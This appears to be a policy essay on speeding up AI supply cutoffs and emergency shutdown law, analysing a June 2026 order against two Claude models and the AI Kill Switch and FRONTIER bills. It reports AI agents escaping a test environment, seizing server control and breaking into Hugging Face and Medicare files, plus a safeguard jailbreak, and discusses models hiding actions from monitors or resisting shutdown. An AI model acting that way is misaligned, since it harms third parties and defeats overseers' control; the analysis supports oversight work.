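# Pre-authorized and automatic mechanisms for cutting off AI supplies quickly

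## What delays a supply cutoff and how delay can be removed in advance

A supply cutoff is an attempt to halt an artificial intelligence (AI) project by stopping its outside supply of computer chips, chip servicing, rented computing or electricity. A government might use one when a developer refuses to stop, works in another country or has lost control of its system, because the project's suppliers may still obey an order when the project cannot or will not. Supply cutoffs are one kind of what legislators and journalists call AI "kill switches". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes possible switches at many levels, from hardware and physical infrastructure to the software and network connections through which an AI system acts. Supply cutoffs work mostly at the hardware end of this range.

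Training and running advanced models takes a great deal of compute, or computing capacity. Most of it comes from AI chips (also called AI accelerators), which a handful of companies design for this work. In February 2024, a group of academic and industry researchers argued that this makes compute an unusually good point of intervention. They called compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and pointed to the small number of firms in its supply chain, according to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*.

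A supply cutoff is delayed while officials establish the facts, agree on a response, look for a law that permits it and find people who can carry it out. The project continues in the meantime. The proposals for faster cutoffs all involve doing some of this work before the emergency.

### What a project draws from outside

Governments already control the sale of chips abroad through export licenses, which are official permissions to send a controlled item to a foreign buyer. Stopping sales keeps a project from adding new chips but leaves its installed ones running, because they ordinarily need no further permission to operate. Suppose a project runs 100,000 chips and expects 10,000 more each month. Six months into a sales ban, it has 100,000 instead of 160,000. The shortage hampers its next, larger model but doesn't affect the model it is running today. Chip failures would reduce the installed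 supply only slowly. If one in a hundred working chips failed every month and nobody replaced any, about 89 percent would still be working after a year.

Servicing covers spare parts, repairs and updates to firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. Withdrawing it makes the number of working chips fall faster, but probably over months, and a project with its own engineers and a stock of spare parts can delay the decline.

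Rented compute is quicker to cut off. Third-party data centers host nearly all current AI systems, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, so the simplest way to stop one is to disconnect the user or shut down the data center. Machines on the owner's premises are harder to stop because somebody has to reach them remotely and the owner may disable the shutoff mechanism. A project that rents its chips can also move to another cloud company if only one cuts it off. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, makes a similar point about AI agents in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*. He says an agent that loses its connection to one company's model can switch to another company's, or to a Chinese model if no American one is available.

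Cutting off a data center's grid power may not stop any computing until its backup generators run out of fuel. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, says in the same article that a shutdown at the scale of one building "could be trivially easy". It would be harder at larger scales because the infrastructure behind a big AI system is spread across many data centers in different parts of the world, and those facilities have backup systems, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). PJM, which runs the power grid from Virginia to Illinois, plans to cut off data centers of 50 megawatts or more during shortages from June 2027, usually with between 30 minutes and a few days of warning, according to ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*. Data centers that lose grid power switch to diesel generators. In the summer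 of 2024, about 60 of them in PJM's territory did so almost simultaneously after a fault on one transmission line made the voltage dip briefly.

### Where the time goes

Detection delay is the time before anyone able to respond learns of the danger. It can be long even for the developer. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Governments have less access to the models than developers do. Even for outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access is still a matter of company policy, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026).

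Decision delay is the time officials take to settle whether the evidence justifies a cutoff, which supply to cut and how widely. It can be long even when the evidence is good. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of what they saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain. An official with less access and only a weekend to decide would probably be no more certain. Choosing how widely to cut is also difficult. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that officials look for the least disruptive intervention that halts the incident, which means comparing several under pressure.

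Legal authorization takes time because the government must find or create a power that covers the order. Mondaq calls the existing legal grounds "muddled and fragmented." The United States used export-control rules when it ordered two Claude models withdrawn from foreign users in June 2026. If no existing power fits, the government has to wait for its legislature to create one. Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, and it was still stalled on September 20, according to The Indian Express.

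Next, the order has to be transmitted to someone who can carry it out. Feldgoise and colleagues call this person or body the "intervention owner" and warn that it may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. It could be a cloud company, a utility or a data center's landlord. Officials need to know who that is and how to reach them at night, and the recipient needs a way to tell a real order from a forged one.

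Execution means carrying out the order. Closing one account may take minutes, but disconnecting a project that shares its buildings with hospitals and banks takes longer unless the supplier has separated the customers beforehand.

Binding time runs from the order, or from the lapse of a permission, until the project's usable compute actually falls. It takes in transmission and execution, and it lasts beyond them whenever the project has something to fall back on, such as generators, spare chips or a second cloud provider. If the stages follow one another, then:

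response time = detection + decision + legal authorization + binding time

binding time = transmission + execution + remaining lag

The stages can overlap, because lawyers can draft while officials deliberate, so adding up their durations gives the slow case. The lag between suppliers complying and the project losing compute deserves the most scrutiny when someone promises a fast cutoff. Chip sellers could obey an export ban within a day, but the project's compute might not shrink for months.

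### What a delay costs

One rough way to weigh a delay is to divide it by the time in which AI capability doubles:

doublings during the delay = delay ÷ doubling time

METR is the usual source for the doubling time. Its staff give models a large suite of tasks that people have also done, and they rate each task by how long the people took. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time of that horizon since 2023 at 130.8 days, a little over four months. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a *MIT Technology Review* article from November 20, also gives a four-month doubling time for METR's original chart. That day, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer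 and more open-ended tasks.

If the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow by roughly 11 percent during an 18-day delay and 60 percent during an 84-day delay.

These figures describe tasks whose success a computer can check, and models do worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam estimates that models reach 80 percent success only on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The benchmark trend gives estimates 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A constant gap would not change the conversion from delay to doublings, which depends only on growth. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world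 horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend implies. If he is right, a delay corresponds to less than 0.15 or 0.7 doublings of practical research ability.

OpenAI's numbers look less reassuring at lower standards of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on 23 percent of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The October agents therefore did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long, so the time horizon at a 23 percent success rate must have more than doubled in seven months. The doubling time seems to depend heavily on the reliability required.

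The pace may also be changing. According to Mother Jones, METR concluded in November that development at Anthropic, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same delays would equal 0.3 and 1.4 doublings. Two months is better treated as a stress test than as an estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

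An industry trend can also mislead when used to judge one project, because a project advances in steps. Eighteen days may change little in the middle of a training run, but at the end they may decide whether a finished model exists for someone to copy. Doublings are the wrong unit for harm already under way, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted three days.

### Three ways to act sooner

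Standing authority is a legal power already in force that lets a named official act without new legislation. It shortens legal authorization most, from the time a legislature takes to pass a law to the time it takes to draft an order. It also shortens the decision stage slightly, because the law already settles who decides. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or disable an AI system, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The bill would also shorten execution by requiring developers of powerful systems to keep the technical means of shutting them down. Its orders would go to AI companies, however, so a supply cutoff would need a similar power over chip sellers, cloud companies and utilities. Texas has something close to this for electricity. Particle.news' *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency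 Cutoffs for AI Data Centers* reports that a state law directs regulators to set standards for disconnecting large power users, including data centers, in grid emergencies.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill immediately against cyber intrusions. His doubt has some merit, because a secretary with full legal power still has to learn of an intrusion and work out where it comes from, and such a law does not change either step.

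Under a reversed default, supply stops unless someone acts to continue it, so an official's hesitation ends the supply instead of prolonging it as it would under ordinary rules. One example is an export license with an expiry date, after which deliveries end. Another is a chip license, a cryptographic permission that a chip needs to keep working at full capacity. The 2024 paper proposed having a regulator renew chip licenses periodically. When a chip license lapses, chips that are already installed stop or slow down. In one version, offline licensing, this happens once the license is used up, without a live connection.

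Permissions that last a fixed period delay a cutoff until they expire. If the need to stop arises at a random moment, the wait averages half the period and can last all of it, so 90-day permissions mean an average wait of 45 days and a maximum of 90. To guarantee a stop within 18 days, permissions could last no longer than 18 days, and the regulator would have to renew every lawful user's permission about twenty times a year. A power to revoke permissions early would shorten the wait, but someone would again have to decide to use it.

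An automatic trigger is a condition, set in advance, that starts a cutoff without a new decision. Feldgoise and colleagues note that refineries and chemical plants have long used such systems to halt a process when conditions become hazardous. OpenAI is moving in that direction internally. Goryachev (2026) describes automated alerts, a 30-minute window for staff to verify them, and an eventual goal of fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. A refinery can measure pressure directly, but no instrument measures whether an AI project is dangerous, so the trigger has to rely on a proxy. That proxy can cause a false alarm, which is a cutoff when no danger of the intended kind exists, or a missed alarm, which is a real danger that starts no cutoff or starts it too late.

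The three arrangements shorten detection only when they include monitoring, for instance if a license renewal requires usage reports or location verification (a check, by technical means or inspection, that a chip is where its owner says it is). Suppose an 84-day delay consists of 50 days of detection, 14 of decision, 10 of legal authorization and 10 of binding time. A standing authority that saved all 10 legal days would save about 0.08 doublings, while monitoring that halved detection would save 25 days, or about 0.2 doublings.

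Stage by stage, with binding time split into its parts, the arrangements compare as follows.

| Mechanism | Detection | Decision | Legal authorization | Transmission | Execution | Remaining lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing authority | No effect | Slightly shorter: the law names who decides | Much shorter | No effect | Shorter only if suppliers must keep a switch ready | No effect |
| Reversed default: export license | No effect | No decision to stop, but a wait until expiry | Much shorter | Shorter: sellers know the expiry date | Shorter: sellers stop shipping | No effect: installed chips keep running |
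| Reversed default: chip license | No effect | No decision to stop, but a wait until expiry | Much shorter, once the rules require the license | No order to send | Shorter: the chip stops or slows itself | Shorter, unless the owner can bypass the license |
| Automatic trigger | No effect without new monitoring | Much shorter: officials choose the condition beforehand | Much shorter, if a law already backs the trigger | Shorter, if the alarm connects to the switch | Shorter, if the switch works unattended | No effect |
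| Added monitoring, such as location verification | Shorter | Shorter, where the evidence is clearer | No effect | Shorter: officials know who holds the chips | No effect | No effect |

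## Measuring existing delays: the June 2026 order against two Claude models

Measuring how long a real response took requires the date, and preferably the hour, when the danger began and when each later stage happened. Nearly all of these are available for the US government's June 2026 action against Anthropic, because the company published the minute it received the order.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switched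 them off for everyone.

### From the launch to the order

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The government found out more or less by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a June 11 call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

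Detection took about two days from the launch. That is quick, but it depended on a call that Jassy happened to have scheduled, and nobody designing a mechanism should rely on such a coincidence. Without that call, the government would probably have depended on Anthropic or Amazon choosing to report the problem some other way.

The decision followed within a day or so. Senior officials held an emergency meeting and then took about 75 minutes to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by phone, according to Digital Today, which relays Politico's reporting. They asked the company to take the models down voluntarily, and it refused. Talks went on for hours early on Friday, June 12, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes. The deadline in Politico's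 account is 24 hours, so the two accounts may describe different demands.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Counting from the start of June 11, the day of Jassy's warning, the decision and legal authorization together took at most about 41 hours. The officials saved time by consulting few people. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and that none was required.

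### The legal instrument

Commerce used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's bureau, can write to a single company and tell it that certain exports need a license. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A government could therefore send a chip seller the same kind of letter that reached Anthropic in a day.

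Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a license "until further notice" before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to either model. It threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the text. Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a statute allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

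The regulation is a poor fit for the letter, because the letter covered every foreign national from every country. A larger problem is that using a model may not count as an export. A person who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets an answer back but never receives the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

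Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. A programmer can, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet under the rules, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export. Rozenshtein, however, thinks the regulations define technology broadly enough that some dangerous answers might qualify. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers, so the Harvard essay seems to have the stronger argument.

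An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and Commerce dropped the requirement a week later. By using an existing power, Commerce had avoided waiting for Congress. A less willing company could have asked a judge to suspend the order, which might have taken back some of the time saved. An explicit power like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act would leave less room for such a challenge.

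### Why a ban on foreigners reached everyone

The order did not formally restrict US citizens. The export rules treat anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign, wherever they are, so the order covered an engineer in Paris, many students on visas in Ohio and some of Anthropic's own staff. To block only the people covered, the company would have had to know the citizenship or immigration status of every user. An internet address gives a rough location and a payment card suggests a country, but neither establishes nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and the order took effect immediately, so it suspended access for everyone.

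How narrowly a company can apply an order depends on which users it can tell apart by the deadline. A few days' grace might have let Anthropic keep serving companies that could vouch for their staff, but foreign users would have kept their access during those days. Commerce could also have exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the start. Rozenshtein warned that this kind of control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

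Anthropic gave the time the order arrived but not the time access ended. The closest evidence for the end time is a notice on Claude's status page announcing the suspension. IsDown's copy of that notice, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), gives its time as 12:50 a.m. UTC on June 13, or 8:50 p.m. Eastern on June 12, which is 3 hours and 29 minutes after the order arrived. Companies don't always post such notices at the moment they act, so the actual delay could be somewhat shorter or longer.

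Amazon's cloud service, which also offered the models, announced at 9:26 p.m. Eastern that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The notice did not make clear whether Amazon had finished doing so. On this evidence, access ended roughly three and a half to four hours after the order, perhaps a little later on other companies' clouds. The government sent one letter, and Anthropic passed the instruction on to Amazon.

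### The way back

Restoring the models took more than a hundred times as long as removing them. On June 26, after two weeks of talks that Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes as intense and daily, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed blocked, and Lutnick could change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because its users were few and known by name.

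Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing it. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1 through Anthropic's own services, with the other companies' clouds to follow.

Anthropic spent part of the interval training a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless coding work. At least some of the remaining time went into approvals. An official told Axios that various agency heads gradually approved the changes (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026), although the ban itself had not needed such a round of approvals. If the original letter had included an expiry date, officials would have had to act to prolong the ban rather than to lift it.

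Cyber defenders complained the loudest. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defenses, and that the halt left them less time to prepare for attackers with similar tools.

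### Whether it was a false alarm

The public learned the government's reasons mostly from officials and allies. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", as quoted by Rozenshtein. Administration officials also said that Anthropic had failed to honor a recent executive order on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Because that order set up voluntary cooperation, the complaint is more about trust than a broken rule.

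Anthropic replied on June 12 that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities found were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. The company argued that recalling models on this standard would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new models. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit code.

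These tests are the best public evidence on the question, and they favor Anthropic, which ran them and has the most to gain from the result. They show only that the findings in Amazon's report were ordinary, not how far the same technique might have taken a determined attacker. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique capability. Anthropic also reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considers both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but this is a secondhand account of a view about the safeguards in general. Anthropic's description also changed slightly. On June 12 it mentioned only that the model had found vulnerabilities, and by June 30 it acknowledged that the model had also written exploit code.

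The lifting of the order doesn't show whether the danger was real either, because officials would have lifted it whether they had fixed a real danger or quietly accepted that the order was a mistake.

Whether this was a false alarm depends on which danger the order was meant to stop, and Lutnick never named one in his letter. If the danger was any bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, it was real, since Anthropic concedes there was a bypass. If the danger was that foreign attackers would gain something they could not get from other models, the evidence suggests a false alarm but doesn't prove it. The second reading fits a national security order better, but it makes the order hard to defend because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models of comparable ability.

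A written condition would have made the question easier to answer afterwards. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to obtain. On Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding would score low on added capability.

### Two slower detections

In June the warning came from a company that had no reason to hide it and could contact the White House directly. Detection went much worse in July, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's published timeline includes several missed chances to detect the break-in.

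In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed some unauthorized internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after a crash, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a server that stores software packages. They took the server offline, added protections and let cyber evaluations resume on July 7. The next day agents got out through the same kind of server again. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 response had not understood the significance of the message board.

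The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems followed on July 11. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI's responders to stolen credentials, and on July 20 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

The delay therefore depends on the starting point. It was nine days from the start of the intrusion, or 11 if the attack began on July 9, the date in Hugging Face's own report according to Fortune (2026). It was 23 days from the first alert, on June 27. That alert worked as it should have, but people saw it and judged it harmless, so the failure that day was in the decision stage. More sensors would not have helped much with that.

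OpenAI then took days to stop a model it fully controlled. It blocked the evaluation on July 20 but did not halt all training and inference (running a finished model) for the main model involved until July 25. It found and shut down another version from the same family on July 29. OpenAI had to find every internal job using a family of models, while Anthropic only had to close public access to two products. An order to halt a whole project would be more like OpenAI's task.

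In a third case, the Australian government reportedly learned on September 10 that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on June 18, 84 days earlier. These dates don't show how much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed and how much came between noticing and telling the government. A government that wants to shorten this delay needs to know the split, because better monitoring shortens only the first part, while a legal duty to report mainly shortens the second.

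| Stage | Order on the Claude models | Hugging Face break-in | Medicare files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | June 9: launch | July 11: intrusion begins | June 18: agent opens files |
| Detection | About 2 days: government hears on June 11 | 9 days: OpenAI makes the link on July 20 | Up to 84 days: government hears on September 10 |
| Decision | At most 41 hours, including legal authorization | About a day after the July 19 alert; staff had let an earlier run continue on June 27 | Government could not start before September 10 |
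| Legal authorization | Counted with the decision | None needed: OpenAI's own systems | Government could not start before September 10 |
| Order or decision to effect | About 3.5 to 4 hours until users lost access | 5 days to stop the main model, 9 to stop a related version | Government could not start before September 10 |

### How far the example carries over to chips

The last row of the table shows how long it took to cut off access to the models. This is not binding time, because the June order took no compute away from Anthropic. The company kept selling its other models and was free to use the idle chips for other work. If Commerce had sent the same letter to Anthropic's chip suppliers instead, Fable 5 would have kept running that evening and for months afterwards.

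Anthropic was also about as cooperative as a target is likely to be. It resisted the informal requests and disputed the order in public, but it obeyed within hours once the order was legally binding. It had a great deal to lose, since it was preparing to list its shares after a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. A secret project, or one in a country that doesn't recognize the order, has no such incentive. Its compliance would also be harder to check. Any customer could see that Fable 5 was gone, but people outside a data center can't easily see whether a training run has stopped.

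The earlier stages are a better guide to a chip cutoff, because officials would face the same uncertain evidence and could use the same kind of letter. But 41 hours is probably optimistic even for those stages, because in June the officials had a demonstration from a source they trusted, one company to deal with, and a target they could reach by telephone.

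## Writing a standing emergency shutdown power into law

The June order took effect within hours because Commerce already had export rules that it could stretch to cover an AI model. A legislature could instead pass a law written specifically for emergency shutdowns. Its drafters would have to decide who may give the order, what they must find first, whom the order can target, what it can require, how long it lasts, who reviews it and what the penalties are for disobeying it. Choices that speed up an order often also make the power easier to misuse.

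The US bill closest to creating a standing emergency shutdown power is the AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Its text first circulated as a draft dated July 13 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026), and the House recorded its introduction as H.R. 9917 on July 23. The draft and the introduced bill appear to agree on the main terms. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists the same cost and revenue thresholds, reporting deadline, maximum fines and testing exclusion for the introduced bill as in the draft. The article doesn't cover the deadlines for petitions and court review, so those may have changed since the draft.

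A competing power appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Most of the bill concerns audits and safety reports, but Section 8 would let the government suspend work on a model. Section 8 is a useful comparison because it differs on nearly every drafting question.

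### Who decides, and on what finding

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of Homeland Security makes the decision, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's cyber-defense arm. The secretary must first consult the secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence, but neither can veto the order. The draft prescribes no form for the consultation, so a phone call to each would probably be enough.

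That is quick only if someone can reach the secretary. In June, senior officials needed about 75 minutes to get Anthropic's chief executive on the phone, and a cabinet secretary may be no easier to reach at night. Department heads can usually delegate their powers, but if hours matter, the law itself should name a deputy who can act in the secretary's place.

The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the secretary of Commerce, who must consult a new under secretary for AI security but does not need that official's agreement. Commerce has the government's model testers and has already issued one such order, but there is also a case for Homeland Security, which has the specialists in cyberattacks on infrastructure.

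The finding matters more than the department. The Homeland Security secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, and the draft lists four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
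- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without authorization (the draft calls this a "loss-of-control scenario").

Only the second kind requires harm. The secretary could act against a model that hid its activity from a monitor even if nobody had yet been harmed, so the past tense is less restrictive than it looks. But the secretary can never act on a forecast alone. Suppose outside testers show that a model can help design a dangerous pathogen, and its developer plans to release the model the next morning. The secretary would have no power to stop the release, because nothing on the list has happened.

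The draft bill lets the secretary give orders only if there is an incident, but some supporters describe this power more broadly. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Rep. Lieu's office, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm." The draft mentions credible risk only in the part about which controls developers must keep ready.

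The FRONTIER Act would allow an order before any incident, on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk." The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The pathogen case would probably qualify. A model that had only deceived its monitors might not, because officials would still have to connect the deception to harm on that scale. Each bill therefore covers cases the other misses, and a drafter could close both gaps by allowing an order on either finding.

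To act on a forecast, Commerce would have to set out the facts and reasons in writing and first apply any methods it had published for assessing the danger. The secretary could act sooner by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would ordinarily get notice and a chance to fix the problem before that order, unless the danger was too close to allow it.

### The exclusion for testing

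All four kinds of covered incident exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. The exclusion makes sense because testers provoke bad behavior on purpose, and developers would have a reason to test less if each successful attack counted as an incident.

It also seems to exclude the event that did most to prompt the bill. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the new power, and Broadband Breakfast raises the same doubt.

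The government could answer that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents inside another company's production systems had plainly left one. But the draft does not define "other structured testing," so OpenAI's lawyers could say that the evaluation was still running. Adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside its test environment would settle the matter.

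The sponsors' other example fits no better. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problem behind the June order, when Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against the two Claude models. But Amazon's researchers were probing Fable 5's safeguards, which looks a lot like structured testing, and the model was doing what its users asked. A determined secretary could still argue that Fable 5 had behaved contrary to Anthropic's instructions in a "high-stakes context," one of the draft's examples of lost control. The looseness of that phrase is a separate weakness in the draft.

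### Whom the order binds

The AI Kill Switch Act applies to a company that operates a covered system, offers that system to others through an interface or hosted service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A covered system is one whose development used more than $100 million worth of compute at US cloud prices.

The revenue test exempts small firms, but it also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and sold nothing, however capable its model. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company whose first product began selling well in February 2026 would stay exempt until January 2027.

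A second gap concerns models that a developer keeps to itself. A company that offers no system to outsiders is not covered. OpenAI is a harder case, since its public products would make it a covered company and an unreleased model could still meet the $100 million test. Under one reading of the draft, the secretary could order OpenAI to stop that model too. But the definition ties coverage to a technology that the company makes available to others, and Broadband Breakfast takes covered systems to be those offered to third parties. The unreleased model at Hugging Face was this kind of system, so the bill should not leave the question to a judge. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers development and internal use, and it applies to anyone who has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

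The two size thresholds, one in dollars and one in operations, will also diverge as compute gets cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour. Training with 10²⁶ operations then takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs about $69 million, so $100 million buys roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If the rent halves, $100 million buys 2.9 × 10²⁶. Over time, the dollar threshold will exempt more powerful models, while the operations threshold will cover models that have become ordinary. Covering too many models seems the smaller mistake for an emergency power, because an official still has to make a finding before anything stops.

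The Homeland Security secretary could fix some of this by rule. The draft requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after, weighing the burden on small businesses against the need to cover work with national security implications. But a company that received an order could argue that the rule went beyond the statute, and the government would be litigating coverage during an emergency.

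The most important limit for a supply cutoff is that the order goes only to the developer, not to its suppliers. If the developer refuses, or no longer controls its system, the secretary's only remaining options are fines and a lawsuit.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a supply cutoff because its orders bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the suspended work. US courts use almost the same words for people who help someone defy an injunction, so judges would have precedents to draw on. If Commerce suspended a training run and sent a copy of the order to the cloud company hosting it, the host would probably have to stop. A power company that sells electricity to the whole building is less clearly participating in the training. A drafter who wants a supply cutoff should list the suppliers by type and let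 the secretary send each one its own order.

### What the order can require, and for how long

The AI Kill Switch Act lets the secretary require action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The draft's examples are stopping inference, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the system down. The list is open-ended, but all the examples concern a finished model, so an order to stop a training run would rely on the general wording.

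The power to suspend a pattern of use is better than what Commerce had in June. The department could have ordered Anthropic to block requests that used Amazon's technique, regardless of who sent them. The block would have taken time, since Anthropic had to train a classifier to recognize the technique, but afterward both American and foreign users could have kept working. When it writes the rules for developers, the department must also consider softer measures, such as slowing a model down, reducing its compute or moving customers to an earlier version.

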